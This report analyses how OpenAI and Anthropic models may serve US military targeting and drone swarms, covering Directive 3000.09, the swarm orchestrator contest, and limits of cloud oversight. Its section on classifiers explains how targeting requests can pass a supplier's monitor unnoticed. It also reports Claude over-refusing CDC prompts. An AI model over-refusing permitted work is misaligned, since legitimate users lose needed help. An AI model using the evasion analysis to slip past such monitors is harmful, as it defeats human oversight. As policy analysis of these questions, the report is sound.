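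Bondar and Mande call the link to the operator the one critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most drones that lose it drift off course or crash. Relying on operators also requires many people. It takes a team of three to six to hit one target with a single first-person-view drone, which the pilot flies through its camera. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, so losing links affects most of the fighting.

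The two armies have responded by moving some functions onto the drone. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukraine. These functions let a drone keep flying towards a target its pilot has picked even after the video feed is lost. Some pilots instead fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers cannot affect.

The extent of onboard autonomy is less certain. Bondar and Mande write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy at the edge and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest, but elsewhere in the paper they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The cautious claim is more believable because they offer it as a correction to "marketing noise". They also give no hit rates for drones with and without these functions, so their paper cannot show how much onboard software helps.

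The cloud limit has a real effect in this setting. A drone that must find its own target after losing contact has to carry the software for doing so, which rules out a model confined to data centres. The same applies to swarms on a jammed battlefield, where interference and limited bandwidth force each drone to carry substantial processing power and act semi-independently (DroneDJ, 2026). A military that wanted to use OpenAI's best model in that role would need a copy of the weights, and OpenAI has refused to put its models on edge devices.

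For small drones, though, the refusal mostly rules out things engineers could not do anyway. The largest language models need racks of processors, and even modest onboard computing reduces a drone's range, speed, endurance or payload, according to an analysis from around early 2024 by CEPA, a Washington think tank. The refusal matters more for ships, armoured vehicles and large aircraft, which have room for a server, and it will matter more for drones as chips and models shrink.

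A weapon also does not need a language model to find its own target. Israel's Harpy drone can circle an area for up to nine hours, looking for radars that transmit within a frequency range set by its operator, and attack them without supervision. Because the drone only looks for radars in that range, CEPA considers its behaviour predictable and does not count it as fully autonomous, though it appears to meet the broader US definition. Keeping language models in the cloud does not affect such weapons.

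OpenAI's first premise would be defensible if it said that an autonomous weapon must carry its own model when it has to keep choosing targets without a link. It would then follow only that a cloud-only model cannot power an autonomous weapon for a heavily jammed front. Such a model could still power one against an enemy with little ability to jam.

The war in Ukraine also qualifies Anthropic's argument, because jamming gives armed forces a reason to build drones that work without the cloud, whereas The Atlantic's source expected them to keep drones connected to it as much as possible. Armed forces probably do both, planning missions in the cloud and finishing them with onboard software.

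### Spoken orders for drone swarms

The Pentagon has been paying companies to build the software that sits between the planner and the drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (13 January 2026) offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touched orders into instructions for a fleet of drones and robot boats. The unit, which buys technology from commercial firms, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the successor to an earlier drone-buying programme. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) reports that commanders cannot follow the Ukrainian practice of assigning a soldier to every drone because they cannot spare the people.

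The organizers were open that the drones would be weapons. In the announcement, Michael Dodd, then the unit's acting deputy director, said the software would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness of these systems". ThePrint's *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes five phases, which begin with software alone, later add "target-related awareness and sharing", and end with "launch to termination".

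Anthropic submitted its bid while it was arguing with the Pentagon about autonomous weapons. A person familiar with the bid told Bloomberg that Claude would translate a commander's intent into digital instructions and coordinate the fleet, but would play no part in autonomous targeting or weapons decisions. The company also proposed joint research on how to develop and evaluate autonomous weapons safely. It did not think the project crossed its red line, because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not establish why.

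OpenAI appeared as a partner in two bids that the Pentagon selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites two people who said OpenAI's technology would only turn voice commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to the weapons or have any authority over targets. One bid, led by the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, places OpenAI's technology in "mission control". A spokesperson said that any support would stay within OpenAI's usage policies.

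According to these accounts, Anthropic proposed the larger role, since Claude would have both translated the orders and coordinated the drones. The accounts come mostly from unnamed people describing limits the companies set for themselves.

Other firms set different limits on their involvement. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI, whose bid also succeeded, were working together on the entire project. Google also won a place but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

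Several defence officials also wanted to restrict generative AI to translating commands and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. That boundary is hard to maintain because translating an order can involve deciding what the order leaves open. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes a sample command from the contest guidance, which tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The drones cannot carry out that command until "threat" is defined. The model has little to add if the commander has already limited threats to armoured vehicles, but otherwise it may supply the definition itself and so determine what the drones react to. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the autonomous warfare group when the contest opened, wanted commanders to express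 "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language, and the broader such an order is, the more the model has to fill in.

Under the guidance, the orchestrator also has to work with an intermittent connection, and it may eventually have to run "in a disconnected, edge environment without access to the cloud". A model that starts in a data centre may therefore have to move to a vehicle or a field computer before the product is useful in a war where communications are jammed. OpenAI's cloud limit, if it applied to this work, would prevent that move for its strongest models.

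The organizers want the software to show operators when they have lost contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". Anthropic considered its bid acceptable on the grounds that a human could always stop the swarm, but this is true only while the stop command gets through.

A smaller Pentagon experiment on 8 January shows how much drones can do among themselves. One leader drone and three attack drones hit three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. The narrator of the Pentagon's video said the leader drone would identify the targets. Auterion, whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the rest to the AI. Auterion's account is more specific and describes a larger human role than the narrator's.

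The contest was due to take six months. On 19 November the Pentagon was still promising to publish the results when it ended, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). So there is no public evidence yet of how well any of these models turns speech into orders, or how often it makes mistakes. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's interest has grown. The autonomous warfare group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request included roughly $54 billion for it. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are now working to deadlines to set it up.

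### Models that anyone can install

OpenAI may not have offered the contest its best technology. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting, says the company would supply only the open-source version of its model and help to install it. This is most likely gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the models are covered by a usage policy and the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone download, change and redistribute the files.

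Unlike users of a cloud-only model, users of an open-weight model have the model file. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model has about 20 billion weights, which take up around 10 gigabytes at four bits each. That fits on a good laptop or a computer in a military vehicle, and OpenAI cannot control the model once it is installed there.

gpt-oss does not contradict the second premise, that no weapon carries a cloud-only model, because gpt-oss was never cloud-only. But the cloud limit cannot guarantee the broader claim that no weapon carries an OpenAI model. A contractor could load gpt-oss onto a large drone without OpenAI deploying anything. OpenAI's usage policy might forbid this, but OpenAI criticized other laboratories for relying on that kind of protection.

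The practical loss is smaller than it sounds. Both gpt-oss models handle only text, so neither could process images from a drone's camera. A vision model would have to describe the scene before gpt-oss could choose among the objects in it. gpt-oss could also translate orders, as in the contest, even after the link to the data centre failed. OpenAI's stronger models, which a planner would most want for weighing a month of intelligence reports, would still be unavailable.

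A drone maker that wanted an onboard language model could also get one from a company other than OpenAI, since others publish weights too. But it would not want a language model for the last few hundred metres of an attack. The programs that recognize vehicles on drones in Ukraine are small and specialized, and OpenAI's decisions about where its own models run do not affect them.

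## Which rules cover autonomous weapons and which cover targeting aids

Even if no weapon ever carries an OpenAI model, the broad claim still depends on its fourth premise, that a person makes the decision to strike whenever a force isn't using a fully autonomous weapon. For US forces, Directive 3000.09 defines which weapons count as autonomous, while other, mostly much older rules set out what people must do before they approve a strike.

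### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. A weapon is autonomous if, after activation, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised. They can attack without an operator's permission, but operators have "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

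The 2012 version of the directive used "human operator" where the current one uses "operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, the new text defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

The directive defines selecting as identifying a particular target or group of targets for engagement. It does not define "engage", which in ordinary military usage means to attack. When a pilot picks out an enemy radar and fires a homing missile at it, the pilot selects the target and the missile only engages it. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, both selects and engages targets once a sailor has switched it to automatic, because its software then chooses which incoming missiles to shoot at. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, discussed these examples with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101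 + Dario v Hegseth*. He said that about 40 armed forces have deployed autonomous weapon systems since the early 1980s.

An operator may select a group as well as a single target. A particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but "any tank of this model" does not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case the directive doesn't settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator's selection still covers those tanks.

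The same drone can fall into different categories. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to fly a whole mission while an operator only supervises. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, which makes the drone semi-autonomous in practice.

### What the directive requires

The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define the phrase, and the US mission to the UN explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who thinks the rule requires people to be involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the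 weapon will be employed", but does not require manual control. On this reading, a commander could study an area, decide to send a weapon there and then leave it to find and attack targets on its own.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is one of the officials who must approve development. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are certain supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, though Basumallik and colleagues report that the Pentagon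 must now notify Congress within 30 days.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor mentioned a "human in the loop". The 2023 version doesn't either. Yet a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may describe what US forces do, but the directive does not require it.

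Under OpenAI's contract, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or policy "requires human control". If that policy is the directive, it requires a review and human judgment at some point, but not human control over each attack. Read literally, the clause might therefore not stop the model from directing an autonomous weapon that had passed its review. Unless another rule required human control, only OpenAI's broader red line would forbid this.

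The directive may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, by early September. No revised text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is still the one to use. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of any change. A looser directive would test OpenAI's assurance that its contract is tied to the rules as they stood when it signed.

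### Why software that proposes targets falls outside

The directive does not apply to "systems that are not weapon systems". A model that reads intelligence reports and lists buildings does not launch anything, so it is not a weapon system.

Building the model into a weapon would not necessarily make the weapon count as autonomous. The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets", as long as an operator still decides what to attack. A model could therefore propose every target in a war without any of the weapons being classified as autonomous.

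Some members of Congress want to close this gap. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon revise its policies, including the directive, to cover AI that may "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change". He argued that many planners with different expertise usually check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to find out how a model reached its answer. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender also favoured oversight, but worried that Congress would be slow to loosen the restrictions as the software improved.

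The Senate Armed Services Committee has instead tried to spell out "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), its draft would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Such records would help investigators after a bad strike. But these requirements apply to the software, and NOTUS notes that the bill does not describe what the human judgment itself should look like. Neither committee's text binds the Pentagon unless it becomes law.

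### One model, four ways to use it

A made-up example shows how much the boundary depends on procedure. A model searches a month of intelligence and nominates 100 buildings as weapons stores. Ten of them are really family homes. Four forces receive the same list:

- In the first, the model advises an analyst, who spends hours on each building and compares the model's reasons with other sources.
- In the second, the model ranks the list, and an officer approves it in batches of twenty, taking about a minute per building.
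- In the third, the list goes out for attack after an hour unless an officer objects.
- In the fourth, the model sends orders directly to armed drones.

Suppose the analyst catches eight of the ten mistakes, the officer who approves batches catches two, and the officer who can only object catches one.

| Use of the model | Who selects the target | Status under the directive | Homes struck |
|---|---|---|---|
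| Advises an analyst | People, after checking the evidence | Not covered as an autonomous weapon | 2 |
| Ranks a list for batch approval | An officer, by approving a group | Not covered as an autonomous weapon | 8 |
| List struck unless someone objects | The model, unless the officer steps in | Autonomous if the list goes straight to uncrewed weapons; probably not if crews attack | 9 |
| Commands drones directly | The model | Autonomous weapon system | 10 |

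An operator who approves targets in batches probably counts as selecting them, because the directive lets operators select discrete groups of targets and sets no minimum time for reviewing them.

The list that goes out unless an officer objects is harder to classify. If the software passes it straight to uncrewed weapons, the weapons select and engage targets without further input, and the officer's power to object makes them operator-supervised. They would need the senior review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only certain kinds of defence. If aircrews carry out the strikes, there is probably no autonomous weapon, because a pilot releases each bomb, even though no one on the staff chose the buildings and the pilot may know only their coordinates.

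If the model commands the drones, its location should not affect which rules apply. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system to include the equipment and services the weapon needs, so a data centre that picks the targets would arguably be part of it. But the directive was not written mainly for this arrangement. Just Security predicts problems for rules that focus on the weapon itself if autonomy shifts to a network of connected systems.

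The senior review therefore starts to apply at the step where the number of homes struck rises from eight or nine to ten. The larger rise, from two to eight, is between two uses that don't require the review. Other catch rates would change the numbers, but the directive would still classify the uses by who selects the target, not by how well anyone checks it.

There is good reason to be stricter about the drones. If the enemy starts using decoys and the model's error rate doubles overnight, an officer approving batches may hear about the first bad strikes and stop. Drones that act on the model's orders can attack many more buildings before anyone notices. This justifies extra rules for autonomous weapons, but not having few rules for the list.

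The fourth premise is therefore nearly true. A semi-autonomous weapon needs someone to select its target, and an ordinary bomb needs someone to release it. Mines are an exception, since they kill without anyone choosing the victim and the directive doesn't cover them. The more serious problem is that the decision to strike can amount to only a failure to object, or a pilot following an order. OpenAI's contract offers some protection because it forbids the model to take over high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. Under US doctrine, a commander approves the target list, so sending the list out unless someone objects would probably break the contract, but having the commander approve many targets at once would not.

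### The duties that apply with or without AI

Horowitz told Schneider that the law of armed conflict and Pentagon guidance on the use of force, not the directive, keep people involved in battlefield decisions, and that both apply to a bow and arrow as much as to an autonomous weapon. The most detailed statement of the law is a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic duties.

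The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, not at civilians. A home does not become a military object just because a model has labelled it a weapons store. Whoever plans or approves the attack must judge whether it is one.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality bars commanders from attacking if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. A model can estimate how many people live nearby, but the law provides no formula for comparing their lives with the destruction of a missile store, so somebody has to weigh the two.

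Attackers must also take feasible precautions. They must do what is practicable to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. What is practicable depends on the time and information available. An officer who has a week and a satellite image from that morning has to do more than one whose troops are under fire. This duty matters most for targeting aids, because a model's answer can be no better than its data. The US strike on a girls' school in the first days of the Iran war reportedly involved outdated data that labelled the school a military facility (NOTUS).

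Software can make the duty to verify targets more demanding. If a model can search ten years of records in a minute for signs that a building is a school, the search has become practicable, and an officer with time to run it has little excuse for skipping it. But the law also tolerates honest mistakes, because it judges commanders by what they reasonably concluded from the information they had. An officer who followed a well-tested system may have acted reasonably even if the building turns out to be a home. The law does not specify an acceptable error rate, but an officer who knows that one nomination in ten is wrong, has time to check and approves the batch anyway is in a much weaker position.

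All these duties fall on people in each of the four forces in the example. They are the strongest legal support for the view that a person exercises judgment between the model's output and the strike. But they are hard to enforce before an attack. A court or an investigator usually asks what a commander knew only after people have died, and a log of approvals may not show what anyone considered.

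### Should lawyers review targeting aids before use?

One way to act earlier is to have lawyers examine the software before a force adopts it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check whether using a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policies, and the directive requires a legal review of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not of software that only proposes targets.

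Those who would exempt targeting aids from weapons reviews argue that the software harms nobody until a person acts on it. They add that armed forces do not review every map, radio and spreadsheet, though these also shape attacks, and that lawyers can advise on the strikes themselves.

The case for including targeting aids starts with the words "means or method", which are broader than "weapon". How a force chooses its targets is plausibly part of its method of fighting. Also, if a model mistakes homes for weapons stores in one case out of ten, a lawyer looking at one strike at a time would struggle to notice, because each mistaken file may look convincing. A reviewer could measure the error rate before anyone uses the model by testing it on a thousand known buildings.

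The second argument is stronger for software that nominates or ranks targets than for software that translates documents or schedules aircraft. A review could be limited to tools whose output normally determines what a force attacks, which would address the worry about maps and spreadsheets. But reviewers would have to repeat it, because suppliers replace language models every few months and a new version may make different mistakes.

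Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects people cannot sufficiently predict. It has also asked them to restrict other autonomous weapons by limiting their targets, area and duration of use. It has not proposed a comparable ban on decision-support systems, but it holds that the legal duties belong to people and that software should support their judgment without replacing it. Under its proposal, states would ban or tightly restrict the drones in the example. Whether the committee would accept the batch approval depends on how the officer uses that minute.

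International negotiations have followed the same division. In 2013 the members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particularly harmful weapons, agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2016 they set up a group of governmental experts. The UN's New Agenda for Peace later called for a binding treaty by 2026. The experts were still discussing a draft text in 2025, and in July 2026 Just Security judged that the main goals had not been met, in part because governments could not agree on a definition. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a result.

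Many governments and campaigners want such a treaty to require meaningful human control, but the meaning of that standard is as disputed as that of the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even a successful treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the ranked list. A separate UN General Assembly resolution in December 2024 addressed military AI more broadly, but it asks governments for their views and creates no duty to review targeting software.

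### Horowitz's case for worrying about decision aids

Horowitz thinks the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" has made this debate harder because "nobody knows what they mean" by it. He was criticizing Anthropic, but OpenAI also uses the phrase. The directive has no such category. If the phrase means any autonomous weapon system, it includes the Phalanx, which few people want to ban. The companies need to explain the difference if they mean something narrower.

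He also thinks the danger that Anthropic and OpenAI argued over is remote. As far as he knows, the Pentagon was not trying to put language models into autonomous weapons, and he doubts that such weapons would pass its review. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* likewise found no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude or any other frontier model in such weapons.

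Horowitz worries more about systems such as Maven, which may give commanders increasingly specific recommendations. He is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. He told Schneider that soldiers who operate weapons have training and standard procedures that may protect them against this bias, but that these do not necessarily apply to senior leaders. If he is right, the cloud limit addresses the less urgent of the two dangers.

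Horowitz's confidence about autonomous weapons depends on the Pentagon following its own rules. Schneider doubted that it would and asked what such rules were worth when, he said, a defense secretary was telling commanders to "kill everybody" on a boat. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, whatever the technology. That is a fair answer about autonomous weapons, but it does little to reassure a supplier whose contract permits "all lawful purposes" and lets the customer decide most questions of what is lawful.

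His ranking of the risks could also change quickly. Russia's V2U drone already comes close to working without an operator, and Just Security reports that American projects such as Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, could eventually produce fully autonomous weapons. People have some chance to intervene after a mistaken recommendation, but none once a drone has lost contact. Someone can reasonably see decision aids as the more immediate problem and still want strict limits on autonomous weapons before they become common.

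Horowitz is less convincing on the cloud itself. He told Schneider that a cloud-only system "almost by definition" cannot power an autonomous weapon, because such weapons generally will not have a data link unless people oversee them continuously. That exception is large, because the directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. The directive also explicitly mentions networked defences in which the weapon is not located at the base it protects. Both kinds of weapon can depend on a working connection.

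Horowitz's focus on senior leaders may also be too narrow. The officer who approves twenty buildings in twenty minutes ranks below a president or defense secretary, and may have had all the training Horowitz describes but still lack the time to open the files.

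## What a cloud supplier can see and stop

When a supplier keeps its model in its own data centre, every request passes through its computers, so it can monitor what customers do, add safeguards and cut off access. It can do none of this for a copy of the weights aboard a drone. The supplier might notice, for example, an officer approving twenty buildings as targets in twenty minutes, which breaks no rule on autonomous weapons. This oversight is the best reason for a cloud limit. It doesn't depend on jamming or latency, and it would apply to ranking targets as much as to directing weapons.

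OpenAI says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". To verify this, it has to see the requests and know what the military does with the answers.

### Claude in a cloud its maker could not see into

A model can run in the cloud without its maker seeing anything. The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how this worked with Claude Gov. Anthropic's role ended when it handed the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Monitoring software gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the software could not block anything. Anthropic also could not alter the model or shut it down. It could change Claude's behaviour only by training a new version, which cloud providers and the Pentagon tested before anyone used it.

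The government had argued the opposite. In March it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour before or during a military operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Emil Michael's four-page memo, which set out the government's whole rationale, also warned of hidden backdoors. By August the government's lawyers had backed away from the claim about access. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that they could not trust the company.

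Judge Katsas raised a better argument for the Pentagon at the appeal hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he thought it hardly mattered whether the worry was about the current Claude or the one the military would need three months later. A supplier with no access to the installed model can still decide what the next one will refuse. This gives the supplier real but slow influence, though the Pentagon can test each new model before using it.

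Anthropic defended itself by showing that it could not watch or stop the Pentagon, while OpenAI reassures the public by saying that it can. If OpenAI is right, it has the power that the Pentagon called an unacceptable risk in Anthropic's hands. Jake Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, asks in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (2026) why the Pentagon would accept the same restrictions with "even stronger tools for enforcement".

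Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the Pentagon itself interprets the laws and policies that OpenAI's published terms refer to. Anthropic reportedly wanted explicit prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI may therefore have better tools than Anthropic but less say over what counts as a violation.

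The tools may also be weaker than they sound. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform, OpenAI says data stays isolated in the government's environment. If the classified service works the same way, at most OpenAI's cleared staff would find out when a classifier flagged a request.

### What a classifier can read

A classifier is a small model that reads a larger model's requests and answers and estimates how likely they are to break a rule. If that likelihood exceeds a threshold, the classifier blocks the request or alerts a person. Some targeting requests would be easy to spot. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to prioritize targets for drone strikes. But OpenAI's contract permits lawful targeting, so OpenAI might have no reason to block such a request even if a classifier identified it correctly.

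Many requests don't reveal their purpose at all. The model that helped with the warehouse strike might have received these:

| Request | What the text reveals | Where the answer goes |
|---|---|---|
| Translate 200 intercepted messages | Intelligence work | A search for missile stores |
| Summarize 30 reports on a warehouse | Interest in one building | The target folder |
| Sort 300 places by the score in the last column | Almost nothing | The draft target list |
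| Put these coordinates into a standard message | A location | An order to fire, or to deliver supplies |

Someone who saw all four requests together might guess what was going on. A classifier could connect the requests if OpenAI stored them and knew who had sent each one. But software such as Maven might send thousands of users' requests through a single account, and a training exercise can produce the same text as a real operation. The red line on autonomous weapons is no easier to enforce, because an order to a drone reads the same whether a person will confirm it or the drone will act on it at once.

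The classifier also has no access to the approval, because an officer approves a target by clicking in other software after the model has finished. The text that OpenAI processes never includes how long the officer spent on the file.

False alarms also make real violations harder to find. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day and 100 of them break a red line. A classifier that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which 95 would be real. At two minutes per alarm, about 42 people with the right clearances would be needed to check them all in an eight-hour day. Mass surveillance generates so many requests that a classifier could miss most of them and still expose the programme, but a strike list may take only a handful of requests, and the classifier could miss them all.

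### Engineers with security clearances

People can learn things that classifiers miss. An engineer who helps connect the model to Maven would know that its summaries go into target folders, and might hear that officers approve the results in batches. Cleared staff cannot be reviewing every request, and OpenAI does not say how many it will have "in the loop", which programmes they can enter or whether they may stop anything.

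The engineers' main job is also to make the models useful. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The records cover the deals that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in July 2025, along with later amendments. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the Pentagon. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher, told Biddle that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing, though this is her interpretation of heavily redacted documents. Still, an engineer whose job is to improve a targeting tool is badly placed to object to how officers use it, and secrecy rules may prevent one who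 does object from telling OpenAI's management why.

According to Tillipman, Altman told staff in March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He said the Pentagon would listen to technical advice but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. An engineer could presumably report that the model confuses two types of truck, but not object that the target list is too long.

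The 2025 contracts also called for the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, described this as a conflict of interest and wanted independent assessment.

### How often the model may say no

Suppliers can also train a model to refuse certain requests. A refusal takes effect immediately and doesn't depend on anyone at the company noticing the request. The Pentagon wants few refusals, and Hegseth's January strategy told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Tillipman asks which provision would prevail if OpenAI's safety stack blocked something the law allows, and the published terms do not settle the question.

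The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one of the contract documents defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security work that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that the company rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none it received was labeled a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later and eventually said it was not final. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI uses the phrase.

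OpenAI's denial is specific and the Pentagon supports it, so the phrase was probably dropped, but it still shows what the Pentagon asked for. The contract for classified networks, signed on 27 February, has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted all the text beneath it.

Fewer refusals do not necessarily mean fewer safeguards, although Khlaaf reads the phrase that way. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. A model that refused prompts with "hospital" and "strike" in the same sentence could obstruct an officer checking the no-strike list, so a military version should refuse less often than a consumer chatbot. It is harder to say whether it should ever refuse to rank targets, for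 example when the supporting evidence is years old, and the published terms do not address this.

### The company in the middle

OpenAI may not deal with the final user if an integrator supplies the model. Integrators build other firms' products into a larger system, as Palantir does with language models in Maven. Tillipman points out that a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may then govern use of the model and may give the developer different rights.

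The integrator also knows more than the model's supplier. Maven handles nominations and approvals, so Palantir's software could in principle record how long an officer kept each file open before approving it. OpenAI would see only the text that the software passes to its model. The clause that keeps intelligence agencies off the service has a similar weakness. Laperruque asks what would stop such an agency from having another part of the Pentagon run a task on its behalf. Intelligence analysts work beside other staff in targeting, so an analyst could do this just by asking a colleague.

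Anthropic's experience suggests that a supplier that monitors its customer closely can expect some friction. An Anthropic executive once asked a company that supplied software to the Pentagon about Claude's use in a military operation. Judge Lin's order names neither the company nor the operation. In his memo, Michael cited the episode as worsening Anthropic's "hostile posture", although he identified no attempt to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

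### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. It would first have to learn of the breach, and Tillipman notes that by then the violation has already occurred. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's 2025 award as an "other transaction agreement", a type that falls outside the usual procurement rules, and The Intercept describes the classified deal as an update of that award. If both are right, OpenAI's right to suspend or withdraw service depends on terms the two sides negotiated but have not published.

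The government can also try to stop a supplier from restricting or withdrawing its model. On 24 February Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might obtain Claude without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Three days later Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Nobody has tested these threats, because Anthropic never tried to withdraw. It promised a smooth handover to another provider and, once the Iran war had begun, offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost.

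There are good reasons for such promises. If a supplier cut off a targeting tool overnight, planners might lose their quickest way to check a target list for errors while the strikes continued. But this makes termination hardest to use during a war, when the military strikes the most targets.

Outsiders cannot check most of what OpenAI says about its protections. The company has not disclosed who receives the classifiers' alerts, whether the Pentagon must approve changes to them, or what terms apply when an integrator supplies the model. The Intercept is still waiting for the other companies' contracts for classified networks.

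### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon objects to suppliers having this kind of power. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said operational control belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (WFMD).

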